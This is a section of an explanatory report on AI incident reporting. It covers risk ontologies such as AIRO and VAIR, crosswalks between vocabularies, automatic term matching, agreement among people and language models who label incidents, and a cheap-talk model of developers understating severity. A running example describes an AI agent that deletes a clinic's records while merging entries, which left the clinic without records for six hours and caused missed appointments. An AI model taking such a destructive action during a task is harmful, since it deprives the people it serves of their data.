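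Merging reports can also hide who stated what. If the authority combines both developers' statements about the cause without recording who made them, each one becomes a fact in the merged data. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) describes grouping statements under a name, but RDF has no standard way to express that the name identifies their source. The draft version 1.2 also allows statements about statements. An authority could record that Developer B blames the model without asserting that the model was at fault, much as FIPA's Semantic Language could express what an agent believes.

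Reasoners are poor at catching clerical errors. If a filer reverses a statement and writes that the clinic harmed the event, the reasoner will infer that the clinic is an incident. It will also accept a report with no end date, because RDF treats a missing statement as unknown rather than as an error. SHACL, a separate W3C language, is used to check that RDF data has the required parts. A reporting system based on RDF would probably need both a reasoner and a SHACL validator.

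### AIRO, VAIR and the Data Privacy Vocabulary

The most relevant ontologies for AI reporting come from Trinity College Dublin. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, describe the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which has 56 categories and 61 relations between them. One half covers an AI system and its use, and the other covers risk. This is how the risk half could describe the clinic's case:

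| AIRO concept | Meaning | The clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to a risk | Permission to delete without confirmation |
| Risk | Uncertainty about the system that could lead to harm | The agent may delete records while merging them |
| Consequence | The direct outcome | Six hours without records |
| Impact | The effect on people, groups, society or the environment | Eleven missed appointments |
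| Risk control | A measure that detects, reduces or removes any of these | The confirmation step added on 12 March |

The distinction between consequence and impact would help here. With it, Developer A, which counted only permanent loss as harm, would have to address the lost access and the missed appointments separately. However, AIRO has no core concept for an incident. It describes what could go wrong with a system, so a reporting form would need more terms for what did go wrong and when.

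The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms to AIRO, including 118 purposes for AI systems but only four consequences and five impacts. VAIR is therefore much better suited to classifying systems than to describing the harm they cause.

Golpayegani and colleagues began in 2021, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, and revised their work through seven versions of the law. They took definitions from the Act where it had them and otherwise mostly from ISO standards. The sources sometimes conflicted. For example, the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, while ISO defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. AIRO uses a third definition.

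The main concepts barely changed over those years, but the specific terms did, so the researchers moved those terms into VAIR. They also kept some purposes that lawmakers had removed from the list of high-risk uses, so VAIR can include a purpose that the Act does not treat as high-risk.

A W3C community group maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which originally covered the handling of personal data. The DPV now has a core of general concepts and a set of extensions (W3C, 2024). The group agreed to add AI to its scope and accepted concepts from AIRO and VAIR. The resulting extension for the AI Act had reached version 2.3 by February 2026 (Golpayegani, 2026, in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*).

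DPV also has terms for incident reports. Pandit (2023) proposed a general incident vocabulary, extended with more specific terms for data breaches and for NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. W3C's *EU Network and Information Services Directive (NIS2)* now defines notices such as the "Early Warning Report" as extensions of a general incident notice. A search for all incident notices can therefore find the early warnings too, even if the searcher doesn't know about NIS2. AI incident reports under EU and Californian law could also be defined as extensions of a general notice.

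### What the ontologies have been tested on

Ontology designers write competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. For AIRO and VAIR, the questions covered whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act, what it is for, how to document its risks, and how to register it in the EU's database.

Deciding whether a system is high-risk takes five facts: its domain, its purpose, its capability, who uses it and whom it is used on. One test case, Proctify, is an invented product that watches students by webcam during online exams. Its domain is education and one of its purposes is "detecting prohibited behaviour during test", which corresponds to an entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Golpayegani and colleagues wrote SHACL rules that check for such combinations. The clinic's agent, which merges duplicate entries in a client list, would probably match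 none of these rules.

The other two cases were real. Uber's identity check used facial recognition on its drivers, and VioGén estimates for the Spanish police how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again. The researchers could describe all three systems and their risks using terms from AIRO and VAIR.

The researchers chose these cases because each was very likely to be high-risk, so the cases can't show whether the rules correctly clear systems that aren't high-risk. The researchers also wrote the descriptions themselves. Proctify's description lists three purposes, of which only one is a VAIR term. The other two, "facial behaviour analysis" and "video analysis", are the researchers' own terms. A company could truthfully list only those two, and a rule that looked for the VAIR term would miss its product. Companies have a reason to do this because high-risk status brings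 extra duties.

Some design choices also limit what a reasoner can do with AIRO. To keep it flexible, the researchers did not specify what kind of thing can have a risk, and they allowed some categories to overlap. These choices are sensible for a general vocabulary, but inferences like those in the clinic example depend on stricter rules on both points, so anyone who wanted to detect contradictory reports would have to add them.

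Golpayegani and colleagues looked at 121 studies that cited their earlier papers. Of the 63 that cited AIRO, 22 reused the ontology, and of the 58 that cited VAIR, eight reused it. Research groups at IBM and Nokia Bell Labs were among those that built on the work. In a related project, *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) applied the five-fact description to 379 uses of AI that had led to news reports of incidents, so the format can handle many kinds of system. None of the reuses Golpayegani and colleagues describe involves a developer filing incident reports with an authority, and they acknowledge testing the ontologies on only a few examples.

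Cybersecurity ontologies have a similar weakness. A 2020 review of 50 of them, summarised in *Structuring Security* (Lourenço, Adão and colleagues, 2025), found that few had been explicitly validated and that most relied on informal review.

### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that maps the terms of one vocabulary to those of another. Companies want crosswalks because adopting a new list of risks would otherwise mean reclassifying everything they had classified under the old one. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's list of risks and Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of tools that connects it to other lists. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools cover nine lists, including those of the US standards agency NIST and the MIT AI Risk Repository. The tools' definition of risk comes largely from AIRO and DPV.

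Each row of a Nexus crosswalk names two terms and the relationship between them, and it can record who made the mapping, when and on what basis. The relationship matters most. Common options are:

- **Exact match:** the terms are interchangeable.
- **Broad match:** the second term covers more than the first.
- **Narrow match:** the second term covers less than the first.
- **Related match:** the terms are associated, but neither contains the other.

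For example, the Atlas page for "hallucination", meaning false or ungrounded output, lists two related risks. NIST's "confabulation" is close to a synonym, but "overreliance", from the security organisation OWASP, means people trusting a model too much. If a lawyer's chatbot invents a court case and the lawyer notices, there has been a hallucination but no overreliance. The Atlas has a separate entry for overreliance and labels the OWASP term only as related to hallucination. A program that ignored this label and treated hallucination and overreliance as equivalent would count the lawyer's case as overreliance.

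Connecting each pair of nine lists would take 36 crosswalks. Mapping eight of the lists to the ninth would take only eight, but it can lose distinctions. The sample code in IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* links both "Violent Crimes" and "Nonviolent Crimes" to the Atlas's "Harmful output". Translating "Violent Crimes" into the Atlas's terms and back would therefore return both kinds of crime. The sample is only meant to show the file format, but real mappings to a broader term have the same effect.

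The tools can also propose mappings automatically by comparing numerical representations of the terms' text or by asking a language model whether two risks are related. The tutorial then calls for "essential human verification". Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to their online demonstration and positive informal feedback, but neither measures how many mappings are correct.

### A mapping that loses near misses

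The OECD separates incidents from hazards, while the ISO draft's "AI system incident" covers both. An accurate crosswalk therefore needs two rows:

```
iso:AISystemIncident   skos:narrowMatch   oecd:Incident
iso:AISystemIncident   skos:narrowMatch   oecd:Hazard
```

Suppose a country has recorded 100 incidents and 300 hazards under the OECD's terms. It sends the records to an international database that uses the ISO term, and a second country translates them back into the OECD's terms.

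| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original records | 100 incidents, 300 hazards |
| In ISO terms | 400 AI system incidents |
| Back to OECD terms, treating the two words "incident" as equivalent | 400 incidents |
| Back to OECD terms, accepting only exact matches | 400 unclassified records |

One translation into OECD terms would make the first country appear to have four times as many harmful incidents as it really had, and the other would leave it with none that anyone could classify. Both fail because the ISO label does not preserve the distinction.

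A better crosswalk would also use the harm field. The program could translate the label as "incident" if the filer reported actual harm and as "hazard" if the filer reported that no harm occurred. If the field is blank, the program should leave the record unclassified, since a blank could mean either that nobody was harmed or that the filer didn't answer.

Evaluation results can need extra fields too. A simple formula, for instance, converts perplexity per token to perplexity per word:

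```
perplexity per word = (perplexity per token) ^ (tokens per word)
```

A crosswalk can convert the score only if the record includes the numbers of tokens and words, however carefully the two measures are defined. With those numbers, the conversion loses nothing.

### Can language models replace a shared ontology?

The strongest reason to doubt the need for a common intermediate language is that it now saves less work. It spares developers from writing a translator for every pair of formats, but a language model can now translate between most pairs without it, and two agents can even agree on a format themselves.

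In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a system called Agora, in which agents begin by communicating in ordinary language. If they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, they negotiate a protocol document, which describes the message format and its meaning in plain text, and write code to handle those messages. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes this process as a gradual move from unstructured dialogue to fully specified exchanges.

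In the first demonstration, an agent for a tour company asked a weather agent for forecasts. The agents ran on Llama-3-405B and GPT-4o. They agreed that a request would contain a location and a date, and a reply would contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of four conditions (sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy). Negotiating the format and writing the code cost $0.043, compared with an average of $0.020 for an exchange in ordinary language, so the format saved money by the third use.

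The second demonstration had 100 agents and 1,000 queries. It cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with ordinary language alone. The agents shared their protocol documents through common databases, and over time they settled on the same documents for the same tasks.

The cost results are impressive, but they don't measure how often one agent correctly understood another. They also partly support shared vocabularies. The weather agents ended up with a schema and a controlled vocabulary, though the vocabulary has no term for fog. Agents in the larger network came to share formats, as people do with a standard. Marro and colleagues recommend existing, human-written standards for the most frequent messages, and a national incident authority would constantly receive the same kind of report.

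The agents in both demonstrations also shared the goal of a successful exchange. A developer's agent negotiating an incident form with a regulator's agent might favor one without a field for outage duration. If the regulator's agent accepted this to reach agreement, the form would lack its most useful number.

Each message in Agora identifies its protocol document by a hash of the document's text, so any change to the document gives it a new hash. A report that identified its vocabulary the same way would make clear which definition of "harm" the filer had used, even years later.

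### How accurate is automatic matching?

Researchers in ontology matching have for years compared automatic translations of terms with reference answers. *Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026) reports results on two standard tests, one for anatomy terms and the other for terms used in organising conferences. The matching itself used a conventional algorithm rather than a language model. The F1 score combines precision (the share of proposed matches that are correct) with recall (the share of correct matches that the system finds).

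| Task | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching anatomy terms | One-to-one matching | 0.832 |
| Matching conference terms | One-to-one matching | 0.438 |
| Working with an ontology | Language model without the ontology file | 0.431 |
| Working with an ontology | Language model reading the raw OWL file | 0.323 |
| Working with an ontology | Language model with tools for querying the ontology | 0.717 |

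On anatomy, 96.3% of the system's proposed matches were correct, but it missed more than a quarter of the true ones. The conference score was much lower. AI incident vocabularies may be closer to the conference case, because they consist largely of everyday words that each organisation defines in its own way.

Rovai found that the one-to-one rule, under which each term can match at most one other, mattered most. Without it, the anatomy score fell to 0.728. But the rule would fail on the ISO term "AI system incident", which corresponds to two OECD terms, "incident" and "hazard". The algorithm would have to match it with one and drop the other.

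The language model results suggest using ontologies and language models together. The model did worst when it read the ontology as raw text and best when it could query the ontology through tools. The model was the same each time, so the gain came from better access to the definitions.

*CQ4OE* (2026), a benchmark for ontologies that language models help to write, matches generated terms with reference terms and describes how the usual matching methods fail. Exact comparison misses paraphrases, such as "client file" and "customer record". Comparison by meaning catches those but can wrongly match short labels, which is a serious problem for incident forms, where the labels are words like "incident", "hazard" and "severity". *GenOM* (2025) uses a language model to describe the terms as part of the matching, which should help with short labels. Its tests used biomedical ontologies with thousands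 of concepts and official reference answers. A proper test of a translator for AI incidents would need reference answers of the same kind.

### What a translator cannot recover

Language models have improved a great deal since the Agora demonstrations and will probably keep getting better at translation, but even a perfect translator depends on what the filer recorded. Suppose Developer A writes, "The agent removed some client entries during a merge. Staff restored everything the same day." A good language model can infer that "removed" means deleted and that the clinic lacked some records for a while, but not that the outage lasted six hours or that patients missed eleven appointments.

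A translator can fill in information missing from a report if that information is public. If a report gives only a coding score of 0.31, for example, a language model can add that higher is better, because anyone can look up how the benchmark works. It cannot add that 0.31 was the best of ten runs, because only the developer knows that. A shared form can at least include a field for the number of runs, so that the developer has a place to report it.

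The translator must also be able to answer "unknown". If the form requires a duration, a language model may invent a plausible one, and a reader could not tell it from one the filer reported. *Whose Risks Count?* requires a word-for-word quotation from the source for every label, which would catch most such inventions.

Translation also needs a shared set of definitions to translate into. If forty developers each use their own terms and three regulators each translate them with a different model, the regulators could get three different counts of the same events, and a model update could change a count from one year to the next. If the regulators agreed on one set of definitions, they could compare their translations and find the errors. They should also keep each filer's original words next to the translated values so that they can redo the translation when the definitions or models change.

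## Tests of whether different people label the same incident alike

A shared definition helps only if people apply it in the same way. Suppose two clerks at an authority read the report on the clinic's lost records, using the same definition of "near miss". If only one of them applies the label, the authority's statistics depend on which clerk handled the report. Several research teams have tested how often people label the same AI incident differently.

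### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of records to which two labellers gave the same label. It misleads when one label dominates, because two people who nearly always choose the common label will nearly always match, whether or not they read the records. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
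```

Chance agreement is how often two people would match if each person used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The table gives kappa for two sets of 100 incidents, one real and one invented.

| | Overreliance on AI? (real) | Serious? (invented) |
|---|---|---|
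| Both labellers said yes | 26 | 0 |
| Only the first said yes | 11 | 5 |
| Only the second said yes | 11 | 5 |
| Both said no | 52 | 90 |
| Raw agreement | 78% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 53% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.53 | −0.05 |

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports rates for one researcher and a group of language models that separately judged the same incidents. The rates imply that each said yes to 37 of 100. If both had answered at random at that rate, they would have agreed on about 53% of incidents (0.37 × 0.37 for yes plus 0.63 × 0.63 for no). Their actual agreement was a little over halfway from 53% to 100%. The rates need some caution, because the paper also describes a sample in which the models had said yes to 50.

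The two labellers in the invented set agree on 90% of incidents but never agree that an incident is serious. Kappa reflects this disagreement, but it is unstable when a label is rare. If the labellers had agreed on one of the five incidents that each called serious, kappa would have been 0.16. Measuring agreement on serious incidents therefore takes a large sample.

Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure of agreement, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two labellers and with records that some of them skipped. For ordered scales such as severity, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. A disagreement between 1 and 4 therefore counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2.

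### The AI Incident Database's hard cases

The editors of the AI Incident Database have labelled incidents for longer than almost anyone. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and found four recurring difficulties:

- **Unclear timing.** Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty components came into use, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care.
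- **Repetition.** One driving system can cause many crashes, and the reports often lack the technical details that would distinguish them. The editors have proposed cataloguing near-identical cases as "variants" of one incident.
- **Harm to society.** YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election fraud content to the users who were already most sceptical of the result. It is unclear whether any individual user suffered harm.
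- **Unobtainable facts.** Saying that an AI system caused a harm means saying that the harm would not have happened without it, and often nobody can establish that.

The database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently.

| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Incidents labelled by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Harm: tangible or intangible, and whether it occurred or could have | 214 |
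| GMF (Goals, Methods, and Failures) | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of failure | 188 |
| MIT | Who or what caused the risk, whether on purpose and when; also seven domains of risk with 24 subdomains | Not reported |

No such test had covered the whole AI Incident Database by mid-2026, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A language model has come closest. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes running one on every incident then in the database, using MIT's taxonomies.

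CSET's developers repeatedly revised their definitions, examples and procedures. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between labellers but did not remove it, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

GMF deals with incomplete reports partly by having labellers save the passage behind each label and explain their reasoning. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) also tells labellers to fill gaps by first identifying the system's purpose, which news reports usually mention, and then inferring the likely technology and cause from earlier incidents with the same purpose. This is a sensible way to guess, but it can inflate agreement, because two people who consult the same past labels will tend to guess alike even if those labels were wrong.

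### What the tests found

In an early test on security incidents, described in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy from calls with twelve experts in mid-2024, tried it on 16 incidents and revised it. Three of the authors then labelled five more incidents. Each could attach several tags to an incident, so they measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that labellers share by the number of different tags they used. It averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The labellers disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third, and about whether an attack would also work on other systems. The index doesn't correct for chance, and the test is weak because it covered only five incidents and the labellers had helped create the taxonomy.

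Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Two team members independently labelled incidents involving children, and the researchers measured their agreement on a random 150 of the 1,331 incidents before the two resolved their differences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the main failure behind it. Kappa was 0.58 for flags marking a plausible worst case. By Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failures as provisional.

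Some tests found far better agreement. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures in services that run AI models into four root causes. They had first tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it where two people disagreed. When the researchers relabelled 31 incidents, kappa was 0.89. The engineers probably also knew more about these failures than newspaper readers know about chatbot incidents.

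*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00, meaning perfect agreement. An engineer at Meta, given six definitions and no examples, chose the same labels as the author for all 20 incidents. With only 20 incidents, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 14%. The engineer had also written a work that the paper cites.

Many fields in evaluation results, such as temperature, need no judgement, but people do have to judge what an evaluation covered. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) had pairs of volunteers rate published evaluations on seven categories of social impact. The pairs gave the same rating to 85.4% of 390 items and differed by more than one point on 3.8%. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.75 for reports released with a model and 0.83 for later reports.

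Evaluation scores also depend on judgement. A toxicity score of 0.31, for example, summarises many decisions about whether an answer was abusive. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined labels for conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people did not all agree about non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models that had all read the same detailed definition. For harassment, the figures were 43 for the people and 38 for the models. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, since three models can agree on a wrong label.

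### Four causes of disagreement

The clinic's case could divide honest labellers in four ways.

| Cause | In the clinic's case | Can a better definition cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | One report omits the eleven missed appointments | No |
| Vague definition | "Harm" could mean permanent loss or any disruption | Yes |
| Overlapping categories | The cause fits both "excessive permissions" and "model error" | Yes, with a rule for choosing or permission to choose both |
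| Differing values | Six hours without records seems minor to one person and grave to another | Only if someone decides for everyone |

Incident reports often lack the facts needed to label them. For this reason, Jiao and colleagues could not assign a category of harm to the child in 112 of their 1,331 incidents (8.4%). Mandatory reporting would help, but even a developer may have lost the logs or never recorded the relevant details.

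A vague definition can leave it unclear whether an event is an AI incident. AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, has an entry about smog from gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object that no AI application caused the smog. Adding one sentence to the definition could settle whether pollution from powering AI counts.

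*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers working on AIAAIC's harm taxonomy produced over 1,000 labels for 39 incidents in nine rounds. They used alpha to find where their labels diverged and revised the definitions there. They expect alpha to rise but never to reach 1. They had not yet tested the taxonomy on outsiders, and people who discuss cases together for months may come to agree without the written definitions getting any clearer.

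Overlapping categories can lower agreement in an otherwise reliable scheme. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two people sorted cases from the AI Incident Database with an average alpha of 0.94, but only 0.43 for the category "AI recruitment". One had put dismissals decided by AI under recruitment, and the other under supervision. A one-line rule would have fixed this. *HarmPot* (2024), a study of how much offline harm social media posts could cause, raised agreement from 0.25 to 0.53 by merging overlapping categories, adding some new ones and clarifying its guidelines. The researchers then stopped trying to raise agreement and decided to publish each labeller's answers separately.

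Rules for choosing between categories can make incidents harder to find. Jiao and colleagues allow one individual harm per incident and code it by its outcome. When a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, they recorded the harm as loss of life, under physical harm. Two labellers following the rule would agree, but a search for psychological harm would miss the case. Allowing several labels avoids this but gives labellers more chances to disagree.

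Differing values are the hardest cause of disagreement to deal with. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Alpha was about zero for the severity of potential harm and −0.20 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where the experts tended to contradict each other. The study attributes this to different professional views of what an AI system should do for people in distress. *Farsight* (2024) found an average weighted kappa of 0.09 for the severity of imagined AI harms, although its raters also lacked facts because none of the harms had happened.

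An authority can still impose an answer, for instance that any loss of medical records for more than an hour is at least moderately severe, and labellers can apply it even if they think it too strict. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a website that automatically labels cases from the AI Incident Database, takes this approach, rating ten types of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) using measurable criteria. Even so, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of only 0.31 between two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research who applied the scale to ten incidents. Most incidents probably involve only a few of the ten types, so a small number of ratings may have had a large effect on that figure.

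### Language models as labellers

Incident collections already depend on automatic labels. A language model assigns the harm types and severities in the OECD's news monitor, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In small tests, recent models label many fields about as consistently as people do, but they do worst where categories are hard to tell apart.

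MIT's two reviewers discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels, which MIT then compared with the labels from eight models. On the causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the consensus more than the reviewers had agreed with each other, and several models matched the reviewers' level of agreement on harm severity and domain of risk. The models did worst on the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four did worse than chance. MIT then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five taxonomies.

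This result is encouraging but overstates the models' performance. One changed label out of ten moves a score by ten percentage points, and MIT tested the clarifications on the same incidents that had inspired them. The baseline was also low. The models were scored on how well they matched the reviewers' consensus, while the baseline was how well the reviewers had matched each other before any discussion. Either reviewer alone would probably have matched the consensus better than they had matched each other, because both helped write it.

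Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026) compared labels from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with labels from three or four people on two topics. For each incident, the labellers decided whether it involved the right subject and whether the harm in question had occurred. The table gives average kappas.

| Decision | People with each other | Model with people |
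|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles: right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Autonomous vehicles: harm occurred | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Autonomous vehicles: both | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: harm occurred | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: both | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people on the combined decision more than they agreed with each other. The field it did worse on varied by topic, so the vehicle results don't show that it identifies subjects well in general. Mengesha and colleagues ran the model only once, and they suspect that one person who matched it perfectly may have seen the model's labels.

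Severity ratings are less dependable. Mylius estimated from spot checks that the tool's rating differed from a person's by one or two points on a five-point scale for about 20% of incidents. Differences were more common for harms that depend on a report's wording than for harms that a reader can count. The tool rates severity from a structured list of harms, without the original articles, because commentary in the articles had led to errors.

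In the largest test, label accuracy varied widely between categories. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models vote on labels for 6,639 incidents, nearly all of them security flaws, and checked a sample by hand. Of the labels they checked, 93% were correct for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, but only 13% were correct for weaknesses in embeddings, the numerical representations that AI systems use to search text.

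Lambros and Wilson attribute the differences to how clearly each category's definition separates it from similar ones. Only 31% of the labels for exposure of a system's hidden instructions were correct, and attackers often expose those instructions to write a better prompt injection, so one incident can fit both categories. Rarity may also contribute, because a small share of a large category's incidents, mislabelled as a rare category, can outnumber the incidents that belong there.

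### Labellers with nothing to lose

Nearly all of these labellers gained nothing from how a particular incident was labelled. Some were testing their own taxonomy and would have liked high agreement, but none faced a fine or a lawsuit over a label. Their results are therefore close to the best case for a shared vocabulary. By contrast, McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company may have to hand over a written record of harm in litigation, which gives it a reason not to write one.

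Honest disagreement over labels also makes self-serving ones harder to detect. Jiao and colleagues found agreement lowest on distinctions such as improper versus malicious use. A developer can choose whichever of the two puts more blame on the user, and someone reading only that report cannot tell whether the choice was honest. Better definitions help by reducing the number of labels an honest person could defend.

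With many reports, an authority may be able to tell whether a company is understating its incidents or the definitions are vague. Kappa and alpha would not show this, because they count a label that is too mild and one that is too harsh as equal disagreements. The authority would need to compare the company's labels with those of disinterested people and check whether the company's are usually milder. In MIT's tests of EU risk levels, the models' errors were roughly balanced, with 57% too low and 43% too high. If the company's label were the milder one in 90% of its disagreements with outside labellers, vague definitions would be an unlikely explanation.

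## The game theory of reporting to a reader with opposed interests

An authority that knows a company tends to choose the milder label will treat that company's labels as understatements, and the company will expect this when it files its next report. Economists have modeled where these adjustments end, and Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of their models into two kinds. In cheap talk, the filer can write anything, because messages are free to send and nobody can check them. In verifiable disclosure, the filer can withhold a fact but cannot misstate it. The severity grade on an incident form is close to cheap talk, while a benchmark score backed by run logs is close to verifiable disclosure.

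### How many severity levels a biased filer can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a well-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. Suppose a developer knows how severe an incident was, and an authority uses the developer's report to decide how strongly to respond. Both want a stronger response to a worse incident, but the developer always prefers one somewhat weaker than the authority would choose. Completely honest reporting cannot last, because if the authority believed every report, the developer would understate each incident slightly, and the authority would learn to correct for it. The reports still convey some information, because an extreme understatement would bring a response too weak even for the developer.

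In the standard version, severity *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The authority acts as if the severity were *a*, and each side's loss grows with the square of its distance from the response it wants:

```
authority's loss:   (a − s)²
developer's loss:   (a − (s − b))²
```

The bias *b* is how much lower the developer wants the authority's estimate to be. The report can only reveal which band of severities the incident falls in, and the authority then acts on the band's midpoint. A developer whose incident lies exactly on the boundary between two bands must be indifferent between the two labels, or developers would shift the boundary. This means that *s − b* has to be halfway between the two midpoints, which requires each band to be 4*b* longer than the next more severe one. If there are *N* bands, the most severe has the length

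```
(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N
```

This length must be positive, so *N* levels are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for a sender who wants the estimate to be higher, which reverses the order of the bands. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof of Crawford and Sobel's general theorem and corrected them in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, so the theorem still holds.

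When *b* = 0.05, the scale can have three levels but not four, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1 and 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is not. The three bands have lengths of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13, from mild to severe. A developer whose incident is at the first boundary, with severity 0.53, wants the authority to act as if the severity were 0.48. The authority acts as if it were 0.27 in response to the lowest label and 0.70 in response to the middle one. These are equally far from 0.48, so the developer has no preference between the two labels.

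| Bias *b* | Usable levels | Cut points | Authority's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |

The last column is the root mean square error. With only one usable level, every report means the same thing, so the authority learns nothing from it. All five levels of a scale like the OECD's are usable only if the bias is below 0.025.

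### Why more definitions do not help

Suppose the authority adopts five equal levels, each with a precise definition, and *b* is 0.05. At first it takes every label at face value. A developer whose incident has a severity of 0.62 wants the authority to act on 0.57. The authority would act on 0.7 if the developer filed level four and on 0.5 if it filed level three, so the developer files level three. Developers likewise file one level too low for every incident up to 0.05 above a cut point, which is a fifth of all incidents.

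The authority then notices that level three covers severities from 0.45 to 0.65 and starts treating level-three reports as severity 0.55, which gives developers a reason to understate severity further. If the two sides keep adjusting in turn, nobody uses level five by the seventh round of filing or level four by the fourteenth, even though every definition is clear. The remaining cut points settle near 0.53 and 0.87, as in the table. Extra levels add no information beyond what the bias allows, although a scale with too few levels can still lose information.

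Reporting thresholds drift too. If a law requires reports of incidents with severity above 0.5 and the bias *b* is 0.1, developers will at first not report those between 0.5 and 0.6. The authority will then read a missing report less favourably and a filed one as more serious, which pushes the threshold to 0.65 and eventually to 0.7. Without audits or penalties, the bias determines the final threshold, wherever lawmakers set it.

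The developer's bias raises its own expected loss. The authority's estimate is correct on average, so developers as a group can't make incidents look milder than they are. Blume, Board and Kawamura note in *Noisy talk* (2007) that the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus *b*². For *b* = 0.05, the developer's expected loss is 0.0184, compared with 0.0025 if it could commit to complete honesty. A developer should therefore welcome a credible way to make that commitment before it knows what incidents it will have.

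The model has other equilibria, including one in which the authority ignores every report. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the equilibrium with the most levels is best for both sides, which makes it a reasonable prediction. Blume and colleagues describe work showing that if misreporting lowers the reporter's payoff, only the most informative equilibrium remains as that loss shrinks towards zero.

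An important assumption is that the developer wants the authority to be roughly right. That could be true if a weak response would leave a shared flaw unrepaired. If the developer wants the mildest possible response to everything, its report is as uninformative as a job applicant's assurance of being a good employee, which every applicant would give.

### Do senders behave this way?

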